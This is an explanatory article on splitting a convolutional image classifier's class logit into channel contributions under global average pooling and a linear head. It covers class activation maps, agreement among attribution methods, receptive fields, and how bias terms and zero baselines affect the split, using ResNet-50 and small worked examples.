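# Decomposing a Class Logit into Channel Contributions under Global Average Pooling and a Linear Head

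## How a convolutional classifier computes a class score

An image classifier is a program that computes a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "garden spider" or "soup bowl", from the pixels of a picture. Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps are called weights. Training adjusts them little by little on labelled pictures until the right class tends to get the highest score. The raw score for a class, before any conversion to a probability, is called a logit.

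The easiest way to see where a logit comes from is to follow one picture through one network. This example uses ResNet-50 because it is still widely used and its last few steps are very simple. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 1.28 million training images.

### From pixels to feature maps

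The input picture is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers (red, green, blue) at each pixel. The first convolutional layer has 64 filters, each a small block of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels and all three colors. The layer places each filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products, then moves the filter two pixels and repeats. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights.

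A filter applied in this way at every position is a feature detector, and the usual word for it is *channel*. The grid of numbers that one channel produces for one picture is its *feature map*, and each number in the grid is an *activation*. Before passing the numbers on, the network applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the two steps as a single formula. With $v_k$ for the weights of filter $k$ and $x_{ij}$ for the patch around position $(i,j)$, it is

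$$A_k(i,j) = \max(0,\; v_k \cdot x_{ij}).$$

$A_k(i,j)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalization to rescale the convolution's sums before the ReLU, but the idea is the same.

Later layers repeat the procedure on feature maps instead of pixels. Each filter spans all the channels of the previous layer, so it can respond to combinations of features, such as a texture next to an edge. The grid gets coarser and the number of channels grows with depth.

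| Point in ResNet-50 | Grid | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Input picture | 224 × 224 | 3 (colors) |
| After the first convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| After the second stage | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| After the third stage | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| After the fourth stage | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| After the fifth and last stage | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |

Each cell of the last grid corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square of the image, but its activations depend on a much larger region because every layer combines values from neighboring positions.

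ResNet's layers are grouped into blocks, and each block adds its result to its own input before the ReLU. A channel in the last feature maps is therefore more like a running total over the three blocks of the last stage, with a ReLU after each addition, than the output of a single filter. Because the last block ends with a ReLU, no activation in these feature maps is negative.

### From feature maps to logits

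Everything between the last feature maps and the logits is the *head* of the network. In ResNet-50 the head has two steps.

*Global average pooling* replaces each feature map by its mean over all positions. For a grid of $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the pooled activation of channel $k$ is

$$F_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j).$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are both 7, so each $F_k$ is a mean of 49 activations, and pooling reduces 100,352 activations to 2,048 numbers. (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, instead write $F_k$ for the sum over positions.) Averaging discards where in the image the channel was active. It also makes strong activation in a small area indistinguishable from weak activation over a large one. A channel with an activation of 9.8 in one cell and zero in the other 48 has the same pooled activation, 0.2, as a channel at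 0.2 in every cell. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out that strong activations on a small object are averaged with weak ones from the rest of the scene and may barely affect the logit.

A *linear layer* then computes the logits. It holds one weight $w_{ck}$ for every pair of a class $c$ and a channel $k$, plus one constant $b_c$ per class, the bias term:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck} F_k.$$

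With 1,000 classes and 2,048 channels, the linear layer has 2,048,000 weights and 1,000 bias terms, about 8 percent of the network's 25,557,032 parameters. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, which many people use to run a ResNet, applies the last block, average pooling and the linear layer in that order, then returns the logits.

A logit has no unit and no fixed range, and it can be negative. To get probabilities, one usually applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

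$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_d e^{z_d}}.$$

In a network with three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Because the probabilities must add up to one, raising one class's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged, as Oh and Noh (2025) note in *Beyond Softmax*.

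When several labels can be true at once, or the question is yes or no, the classes should not compete, so the standard choice is the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z_c})$, which treats each class separately. The same three logits then give about 0.993, 0.953 and 0.5, and changing the second logit would not affect the first score. Both kinds of classifier can use identical steps to compute the logits.

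### Why designers replaced the large heads

Earlier convolutional networks had much bigger heads. They put all the activations of the last feature maps into one long list and passed it through fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight for every output. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of VGG-11, a fairly simple network of this type. Its first fully connected layer needs a matrix of 25,088 by 4,096 weights, which takes up almost 400 MB of memory. That matrix holds about four times as many weights as all of ResNet-50.

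Lin and colleagues proposed replacing the fully connected layers with global average pooling, mainly to reduce overfitting rather than to save memory. Fully connected layers overfit when they adapt to accidents of the training pictures and then do worse on new ones. Designers had limited this with dropout, which sets a random half of the activations to zero during training. Pooling has no weights to fit, so it cannot overfit. It is also less sensitive to small shifts of the object. Their design also made the last layer easier to interpret. The network had exactly one final channel per class, and the mean of that channel's feature map went straight into the softmax as the class's score, so one could look at the "cat" map and see roughly where the cat was.

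*Network in Network* gives decent but not overwhelming evidence for the overfitting argument. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, its network had a test error of 11.59 percent with a fully connected layer, 10.88 percent with dropout added, and 10.41 percent with pooling instead. The last two differ by 47 pictures out of 10,000. In a more conventional network, the error with pooling (16.46 percent) was lower than with the fully connected layer alone (17.56 percent) but higher than with dropout added (15.99 percent). Pooling helped in both networks, but how much it helped depended on the layers below.

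A year later, in *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) used the idea in GoogLeNet, their entry in the 2014 ImageNet competition. They found that replacing fully connected layers with average pooling raised accuracy by about 0.6 percent, although they still needed dropout. They also put a linear layer between the 1,024 pooled activations and the softmax, so that other people could adapt the network to a new list of classes. They called this "mostly convenience" and expected no major effect.

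The extra linear layer may well matter little for accuracy, but it matters a lot for explaining a score. In the 2013 design, the logit for "cat" is the mean of the "cat" channel, so it comes from that channel alone. With a linear layer between the pooled channels and the logits, all classes share the same channels and differ only in the weights applied to them.

ResNet kept the linear layer, and averaging over positions remains common. The five ImageNet classifiers that Karjauv tested in 2026 (EfficientNet, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, Swin and MaxViT) all pool a 7 by 7 grid, with 768 to 2,048 channels. Swin is a transformer and MaxViT a hybrid, so the practice extends beyond purely convolutional networks. The heads differ, though. ConvNeXt, for instance, has a normalization step between the pooling and the linear layer.

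### Which channels produced the score?

A logit is one number, and in ResNet-50 it depends on 2,048 channels. Which of them produced it?

A network can classify an image correctly by relying on the wrong part of it, such as the water around a boat, and then fail when the boat is on a trailer. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), crowd workers reviewed five channels for each of 232 ImageNet classes and judged 160 of the 1,160 class-channel pairs spurious, meaning that the channel picked up something not essential to the class. To know whether such a channel matters for a given prediction, one has to know how much it contributed to the class score.

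When the head is linear, each channel's contribution is easy to compute because the logit is already a sum with one term per channel. Interpreting a contribution is harder. Suppose a channel active on wheels adds 0.6 to the logit for "bicycle". This is the difference between the logit for the actual picture and the logit if the channel's pooled activation were zero and every other channel stayed the same. There may be no real picture that produces those activations. The contribution also doesn't identify what activated the channel, which might have been a wheel or a round window.

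An invented network with four channels and a bias term of −0.1 for the class "bicycle" can help distinguish some easily confused quantities.

| Channel | Pooled activation $F_k$ | Weight for "bicycle" $w_{ck}$ | Contribution $w_{ck}F_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The logit is 0.2 + 0.0 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Channel 1 has the largest activation, channel 2 has the largest weight, and channel 3 contributes most.

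A channel's *activation* depends on the image and is the same for every class, so a very active channel may have almost nothing to do with the class being scored.

The *weight* depends on the channel and the class. After training, it is the same for every image, including images in which the channel is inactive. Oh and Noh state two assumptions people tacitly make when they read such weights: that a larger weight means a more important channel, and that a positive sign means evidence for the class and a negative sign evidence against it. Arithmetic alone makes the first assumption doubtful, since a small weight on a channel with large activations can contribute more to the class score than a large weight on a channel with small activations.

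The *channel contribution*, $w_{ck}F_k$, depends on the picture, the channel and the class. For one picture, ResNet-50 has 2,048 pooled activations but 2,048,000 contributions, one for each pair of channel and class. In a network like this one, where pooled activations are never negative, a contribution can't have the opposite sign to its weight, but its size depends on both the weight and the activation.

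The literature uses the word "importance" for more than one of these quantities. Zhou and colleagues use it for the weight. *Grad-CAM* (2016) defines "neuron importance weights" as gradients (rates of change of the logit with the activations) averaged over positions. In a network with pooling and a linear head, these equal the class weights up to a constant factor. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) instead defines feature importance as the weight times the average activation over pictures of the class, which is an average contribution. Channel 2 in the table would be highly important if judged by its weight. Judged by its average contribution, it would be unimportant if its activation were as low in other bicycle pictures as it is in this one.

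Selecting a few channels by weight can mislead in a real network too. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a linear "decision layer". They tested how much of a ResNet-50's performance depends on the channels with the largest weights. With all 2,048 channels, it classified 74.03 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 58.46 percent with only the ten largest weights for each class, and 55.22 percent with those ten removed and all the others kept. In a version trained to resist deliberately misleading pictures, the remaining channels did better than the top ten, at 34.65 against 28.99 percent. The top ten clearly matter, but a description limited to them would omit channels that, in the standard network, can classify more than half the pictures correctly without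 them. Ranking channels by their contribution to each picture's score might have selected a different ten.

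## Class activation mapping networks of 2015: a class score that splits exactly by channel

Zhou and colleagues wanted to find the part of a picture that leads a classifier to its choice, such as the toothbrush in a photograph of someone brushing their teeth. Their method, class activation mapping, uses the same sum as the channel contributions but groups the terms by location instead of by channel.

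### One sum, two orders of addition

Take the logit of a network with average pooling and a linear layer, and write out the mean inside each pooled activation:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}F_k = b_c + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \frac{w_{ck}\,A_k(i,j)}{HW}.$$

Apart from the bias term, the logit is a sum of many small terms, one for each pair of channel and position. The order of addition makes no difference to the total. Adding over positions first gives one number per channel, the channel contribution $w_{ck}F_k$. Adding over channels first gives one number per position:

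$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{ck}A_k(i,j), \qquad z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j).$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map, and its mean plus the bias term is the logit. (In Zhou and colleagues' own version the map adds up to the logit directly, because they use sums instead of means and set the bias to zero.)

The linear layer and the pooling can therefore swap order. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) note in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that one can apply the linear layer at every position first, as a 1-by-1 convolution, and average afterwards. The classifier is mathematically the same, but it now has one map per class, much like the 2013 design of Lin and colleagues. In this way, one can compute a "cat" map of sorts for a ResNet.

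### A worked example

Suppose a network has three channels, a final 2 by 2 grid of positions, and the classes "dog" and "cat". The table lists each feature map's values in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right.

| Channel | Feature map | $F_k$ | Dog weight | Dog contribution | Cat weight | Cat contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
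| 2 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias term | | | | 0.2 | | −0.1 |
| Logit | | | | **3.2** | | **3.4** |

The network predicts "cat" by a small margin. Channel 1 is the most active and raises the dog logit relative to the cat logit, but channel 2, active at a single position, lowers the dog logit and raises the cat logit enough to reverse the order.

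To get the class activation map for "dog", multiply every activation by its channel's dog weight and add up each column:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Channel 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dog map | 6.5 | 6.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The dog map averages 3, and adding the bias gives a class score of 3.2. The cat map, (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5), averages 3.5, and adding its bias gives 3.4.

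The map adds the channels together at each position, so the −1.5 at the bottom left can't be separated into −2 from channel 2 and 0.5 from channel 3 using the map alone. A channel's contribution doesn't record position, so channel 1's would still be 3 if its activity were in the bottom row.

### What Zhou and colleagues built

Zhou and colleagues adapted three well-known networks: AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet. AlexNet and VGGnet ended in large fully connected layers, so their logits did not split exactly by channel. GoogLeNet already had average pooling and a linear layer, but its last grid was only 7 by 7, which made for coarse maps. Zhou and colleagues removed everything after the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and VGGnet, and cut GoogLeNet off at an earlier layer to get a finer grid. That left grids of 13 by 13 for AlexNet and 14 by 14 for the other two. They then added a convolutional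 layer with 1,024 channels, average pooling and a linear layer to each network, and trained the result further on ImageNet.

The networks got somewhat worse at classification. Top-1 error is the percentage of pictures for which the highest-scoring class is wrong. Top-5 error is the percentage for which the right class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, rebuilt | Top-5 error, original | Top-5 error, rebuilt |
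|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 31.2 | 33.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 26.3 |
| AlexNet with two more convolutional layers | 42.6 | 44.9 | 19.5 | 20.9 |

The paper reports that accuracy usually drops by 1 to 2 percent, which fits the top-5 figures better than the top-1 figures. AlexNet's accuracy dropped far more until the researchers added convolutional layers to compensate for the fully connected layers they had removed.

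The exact split therefore applies to scores from the rebuilt networks but not to those from the original VGGnet, which has different weights and a different head.

The rebuilt networks could locate objects without training on marked locations. Each predicted box enclosed the largest connected region where the map exceeded 20 percent of its maximum. A top-5 localization counts as correct if one of five guesses has both the right class and a well-placed box. On the ImageNet test set, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a top-5 localization error of 42.9 percent, or 37.1 percent with a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes. The lower figure is within 3 percentage points of the 34.2 percent error of an AlexNet trained on hand-drawn boxes, though a GoogLeNet trained with boxes reached 26.7 percent.

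Localization tests class activation maps only indirectly. A map that covers the dog gives a good bounding box, but if the classifier had relied on the leash, an accurate map would highlight the leash and get a worse localization score. Splitting the class score by channel needs no such test because it is arithmetic.

Near the end of the paper, Zhou and colleagues also ranked the channels for each class by weight and looked at the pictures that activated the top channels most. For "lakeland terrier", these channels responded to dog faces and body fur. For "living room", in a network trained on scenes, they responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces. The researchers concluded that the network learns something like a bag of words, with each channel as a word. The comparison suits the head, which adds up evidence regardless of where it appeared in the picture. But the ranking uses only the weights,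 so it describes the class as a whole rather than any particular picture.

### When the split is exact

The split depends on the head but not on how the network computed its last feature maps, so it holds for any image and any earlier layers.

The class score splits exactly by channel only if no nonlinear step mixes the channels after pooling. A hidden layer with a ReLU, or a normalization step that rescales each channel by a quantity computed from all of them, would make each channel's effect depend on the values of the others. We then couldn't credit a fixed amount to each channel.

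Dropout must be off. This rarely causes trouble in practice, but if the network is left in training mode, the contributions and logits will change from run to run.

The score must also be the logit, not the probability. With only these two classes, softmax turns the logits 3.2 and 3.4 into probabilities of 0.450 for "dog" and 0.550 for "cat". Setting channel 1 to zero lowers the dog probability by 0.219, while setting channel 2 to zero raises it by 0.336. Setting channel 3 to zero changes nothing, because that channel adds 0.5 to both logits. If these effects were additive, the three channels together would lower the dog probability by 0.117. They actually lower it by 0.124, from 0.574 with the bias terms alone to 0.450. The gap is small here but could be larger in other cases.

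Global max pooling replaces each feature map with its largest activation instead of its mean, so the three pooled activations become 4, 2 and 1. The dog logit is then 6 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 4.7, which is still an exact sum of the channel contributions and the bias. However, averaging the dog map over positions no longer recovers the logit. The map is unchanged, with a mean of 3 and a maximum of 6.5, and neither gives 4.7 after adding the bias, because the channels peak at different positions.

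Zhou and colleagues trained a GoogLeNet with max pooling to compare with the average-pooling version. Its top-1 classification error was almost the same (35.6 percent against 35.0), and its localization error was slightly higher (57.8 percent against 56.4). They expected localization to differ because every part of the object that activates a channel raises the channel's mean, while only the strongest part determines its maximum.

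### Why several attribution methods agree here

An attribution method divides a network's output among its inputs or among activations inside it. Different methods often give different results on deep networks, but on a linear head, four of the best known all assign channel $k$ a contribution of $w_{ck}F_k$ to the score for class $c$.

Gradient times activation is the easiest to check. The gradient of the logit with respect to $F_k$ is $w_{ck}$, so multiplying it by the activation $F_k$ gives $w_{ck}F_k$.

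Ablation to zero subtracts the logit without the channel from the logit with it, so all other terms cancel. Removing channel 1 lowers the dog logit by 3, from 3.2 to 0.2.

Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a baseline, moves in a straight line to the actual activations and averages the gradient along the way. With a baseline of zero, the attribution of channel $k$ is

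$$F_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial F_k}(\alpha F)\,d\alpha = F_k\,w_{ck},$$

since a gradient that is the same everywhere is its own average. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, get half this value in their derivation for the last layer. The factor of one half must be a slip: the three dog terms would add up to 1.5, whereas the logit exceeds its baseline value by 3. It doesn't affect the paper's conclusions, which hold for any positive multiple.

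Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. Its basic rule gives each input a share of the logit in proportion to the input's part in the sum:

$$R_k = \frac{w_{ck}F_k}{z_c}\, z_c = w_{ck}F_k.$$

The bias term has its own share of the class score. Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*, apply the rule one step further back, to the average pooling. There it divides each channel's contribution among positions in proportion to activation, which recovers the terms $w_{ck}A_k(i,j)/HW$ of the double sum.

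Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. The equality then no longer holds exactly, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that the error is largest when the denominator is small. A constant of 0.1 would shrink every dog term by about 3 percent if the logit were 3.2, and by half if it were 0.1.

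Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove the general result behind these calculations in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They ask whether the attributions of any group of inputs add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. This holds in the example, where removing channels 1 and 2 lowers the dog logit by 2.5, the sum of their contributions (3 − 0.5). The methods they study pass this test for groups of every size only if the model is linear, in which case all the methods give the same values.

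Not every method falls into line, though. Fel and colleagues work out what several others return on a last layer. They do this for "concepts", which are directions in the space of activations, but a single channel is just a special case. For the dog logit, their formulas and the calculations above give:

| Method | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation, ablation to zero, integrated gradients from zero, basic relevance propagation | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
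| Gradient alone, or averaged over noisy copies of the activations (SmoothGrad) | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the gradient over noisy copies (VarGrad) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average logit under random masks that leave the channel intact (RISE) | 3.2 | 1.45 | 1.95 |

RISE ranks the channels in the same order as their contributions, but each channel's value also includes the bias and half of every other channel's contribution. VarGrad can't distinguish the channels because the gradient is constant, so its variance is zero for all of them.

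The gradient measures how sensitive the logit is to a channel, which differs from how much the channel contributes. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments, one that grows by a factor of 1.05 in ten years and one that grows by a factor of 10. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the factors. But if the investor had put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first would supply \$105,000 of the final capital and the second \$10,000. A channel's weight is like the growth factor, and its contribution is like the final sum. For the same reason, *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) notes that, of two features with the same weight, the one that occurs more often will be more important on average.

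The agreement can also be useful in training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) considers penalties that discourage a model from relying on a given concept. For a linear readout, the squared-attribution penalties it compares all reach zero under the same condition, when the weights have no component in the concept's direction, so the choice among them matters much less than in a nonlinear model.

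However, the four methods agree because the linear head fixes each channel's contribution, so their agreement shouldn't be counted as four independent confirmations. They would agree just as well on a channel that responds to a watermark.

### A position on the map is not a patch of the picture

A class activation map divides the logit among positions in the last feature maps. People usually display it by enlarging it to the size of the picture and laying it on top. Each position depends on a much larger part of the picture than its cell covers, so we can't conclude that the pixels under a bright cell produced the score.

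The receptive field of a position is the region of the picture that can affect its activations. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width in a network where each layer feeds only the next:

$$r = 1 + \sum_l (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i,$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the number of cells by which layer $i$ moves its filters at each step. For the rebuilt VGGnet of 2015 this comes to 228 pixels, slightly more than the width of the whole 224-pixel picture. Yet on the enlarged map each position covers a square only 16 pixels wide.

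A row of the last feature maps depends on pixels beyond those directly beneath it. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a similar network in which the lower 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps could not affect the output. Those 9 rows lie over the lowest 144 rows of pixels, but only the lowest 54, about 24 percent of the picture, had no influence on the score.

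Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of input pixels on a unit follows a bell curve and is substantial in only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. This probably explains why enlarged class activation maps so often look right, and why they did well at localization.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this more directly by searching for small pixel changes that would push the activations at one position toward zero, then recording where in the picture those changes fell. In a photograph of a bear, some positions of a ResNet-101 depended mostly on one part, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In the deeper of their face recognition networks, positions at the top of the grid depended on the center of the face. These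 few examples show that an enlarged map can't be assumed to be accurate, but not how often it is badly off.

Large receptive fields make it harder to find out what a channel was responding to, but they don't make the channel contributions wrong, because those contributions involve no positions.

### The CALM paper's objections

Kim and colleagues have other criticisms of class activation maps. Before display, the usual procedure sets negative values to zero and divides the rest by the maximum, so the dog map (6.5, 6.5, −1.5, 0.5) becomes roughly (1, 1, 0, 0.08). The network never uses these new values, and their average is no longer meaningful. The bottom-left position gets a zero, as if it had no effect, but removing its contribution would raise the dog logit by 0.375.

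They also point out that adding the same constant to the maps of all classes changes the displayed map but not the probabilities. For example, adding 2 to every value of the dog and cat maps changes the displayed dog map to about (1, 1, 0.06, 0.29), which makes the bottom of the picture seem to matter more.

Most of this criticism concerns the rescaled map used for display. Kim and colleagues say that class activation mapping violates completeness, and they are right about the rescaled map, which they compare with the probability. The original map is complete with respect to the logit once the bias term is included. The objection about the added constant is more serious because it doesn't depend on rescaling. It applies to any explanation of a softmax classifier that starts from a single logit, including a decomposition by channel.

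Class activation latent mapping (CALM), an alternative to class activation maps, computes the joint probability, for each position, that the evidence is there and that the class is correct. These values add up to the class probability, so the map fully accounts for the quantity users usually care about. In a test of locating the body parts that differ between pairs of bird species, CALM's mean precision was 34.3 percent with one training method and 27.3 percent with another, compared with 29.6 percent for class activation maps. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.5 percent to 70.4 or 70.6 percent, depending on the training method.

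CALM's positions are still positions in the last feature maps, so the problem of receptive fields remains. Its class probability is an exact sum over positions, but because it applies a softmax at every position before summing, the channels no longer combine linearly and the logit is no longer an exact sum over channels.

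## The ResNet-50 head: bias term, zero point and scale

ResNet-50's logits split exactly by channel without any change to the architecture, but the contributions depend on how we handle the bias term and which activation value we treat as "channel absent."

### Where to put the bias term

The bias term $b_c$ is the logit that class $c$ would get if every pooled activation were zero, and it belongs to no channel. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had "little to no impact" on classification. They didn't test a ResNet, so this is only indirect evidence about ResNet-50.

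Deleting the bias terms from a trained network changes its logits. In the example with three channels, "dog" has a bias of 0.2 and "cat" a bias of −0.1, so deleting them would lower the "dog" logit from 3.2 to 3.0 and raise the "cat" logit from 3.4 to 3.5. The biases affect the choice between the two classes only through their difference. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that adding biases multiplies the odds of one class against another by $e$ to the power of that difference. Here the factor is $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35 in favor of "dog".

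The simplest way to keep the sum complete is to list the bias as a separate term. An appendix to *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) supports this, in reply to Zhou and colleagues. The bias doesn't need to be set to zero to draw a class activation map, because it drops out of the gradient of the logit with respect to the feature maps. It is also the same for every image, so it can't explain anything specific to one of them.

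*CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024) instead adds the bias at every position in the map. The dog map (6.5, 6.5, −1.5, 0.5) becomes (6.7, 6.7, −1.3, 0.7), and its mean is the full logit of 3.2. Adding the bias equally everywhere is a convention, since it doesn't come from any position.

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a complete map, one whose values add up to the class probability. Restoring the bias isn't enough for that, because softmax is not linear. In the example, applying softmax at each of the four positions and then averaging gives "dog" a probability of 0.599 instead of the network's 0.450, which changes the predicted class from "cat" to "dog". CAPE therefore defines a new output, a weighted average of the probabilities at each position, with more weight on positions where the map is high on average across classes. Without further training, this output would give "dog" 0.90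 in the example, so they train the new output layer to imitate the original one. They tested the method on ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer. The resulting map adds up exactly to CAPE's probability, but not to the original network's.

A third option is to absorb the bias into the baseline. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, do this in a method for detecting pictures unlike the training data. They move the origin of the feature space to

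$$o = -(W^T)^+\, b,$$

where $W^T$ has one row of weights per class and $(\cdot)^+$ is the pseudo-inverse. If no class's weights are a weighted sum of the other classes' weights, every logit is then exactly $\sum_k w_{ck}(F_k - o_k)$, with no constant left over. In the example, $o$ is about (−0.07, 0.09, −0.02), and the dog contributions become 3.10, −0.41 and 0.51.

Two of the three baseline values are negative, which no image can produce because the activations come after a ReLU. The baseline also isn't unique, because ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels and only 1,000 biases to cancel. Infinitely many baselines would work, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one closest to zero. For a split by channel, keeping the bias as a separate term is easier to defend, because each contribution then depends only on that channel's activation and weight.

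### How much biases matter, and when they grow

The weight file of a ResNet-50 contains the 1,000 biases in its head. Several studies have measured the combined effect of the biases in all layers. In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016), a network trained without any biases classified 44.5 percent of images correctly, compared with 47.1 percent for the same network with biases. The biases in the head can account for only part of that difference.

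*A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* (2019) reports how much of a class score comes from biases anywhere in the network and how much comes from the pixels. For ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, biases accounted for about 81 percent of the score on average over 100 ImageNet pictures. When the logit is split at the last layer, nearly all of those biases are already inside the pooled activations, so a channel contribution of 3 may include a large part that hardly varies from picture to picture. Splitting the score at an earlier layer makes more of these biases explicit, because a complete sum then needs bias terms from every layer above, as *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) shows.

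Biases can also determine a prediction. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) compares small ResNets on CIFAR-10 that differ in their normalization layers. In some, including the one with batch normalization, the biases of the whole network accounted for most of the gap between the two highest logits. In another, they seemed to raise the runner-up's logit more. Some models without bias parameters learned to use the edges of the image to compute a constant for the class logits, so a network can have an effective bias even when there is no $b_c$ to report.

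Biases grow when some classes are much more common than others. By Bayes' rule, the log probability of a class given a picture includes the log of the class's overall frequency. *Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) points out that differences in log frequency act as biases added to the logits. If one class has 100 times as many training pictures as another, the difference is $\ln 100$, about 4.6, which is much larger than the biases in the example. *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective* (2021) gives the offset for a class as the log of its share plus the log of the number of classes. This offset is zero when all classes are equally common, and about −2.3 for a class with a tenth of an equal share. ImageNet's classes are roughly similar in size, which may be why Zhou and colleagues lost so little by dropping the bias.

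Some people set the bias by hand before training starts. A forum thread, *Initialize bias using class probabilities*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who advises setting the bias so that a yes-or-no classifier with one positive example for every ten negatives initially predicts a probability of 0.1. With a sigmoid, that means a bias of about −2.2. Without this initialization, the network spends its first steps mostly learning the bias.

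*Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the connection on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest. The network's output for a single-colored image closely followed the class frequencies. Without the bias terms, the match disappeared. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that the bias of a perfectly trained network encodes the class probabilities for an image with average features.

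The simplified model normalizes its features to have zero mean, but ResNet-50's pooled activations are never negative, so their means are usually above zero. The bias in the proof therefore corresponds to ResNet-50's logit at average activations, $b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\bar F_k$, where $\bar F_k$ is the mean of $F_k$ over some set of images. A common class can have a higher logit at average activations because of its weights, even if $b_c$ is not unusual.

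### A movable zero

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that an explanation can depend on where the input's zero lies. They trained a network to read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same images with values from −1 to 0, keeping all the weights and adjusting only the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. The two networks had identical outputs and gradients, but gradient times input gave different explanations because the input had changed. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline had the same problem. In a further experiment, they designed the shift to make the explanation of a digit look like a hand-drawn cat.

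The same argument applies to pooled channels. Add a constant $m$ to channel $k$ for every picture, and subtract $w_{ck}m$ from each class's bias:

$$w_{ck}(F_k + m) + (b_c - w_{ck}m) = w_{ck}F_k + b_c.$$

Adding $m$ to a channel and subtracting $w_{ck}m$ from each class's bias leaves every logit the same, but the channel's contribution grows by $w_{ck}m$. In the example, adding 1 to channel 1 raises its dog contribution from 3 to 4.5 and lowers the dog bias from 0.2 to −1.3.

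There is good reason to use zero as a default, since ResNet-50 wasn't built with a shifted channel, and a channel's average after the ReLU is zero only when its input didn't exceed the threshold anywhere in the picture. But training sets the threshold too, and a channel that is active in nearly every picture hardly ever has an average of zero.

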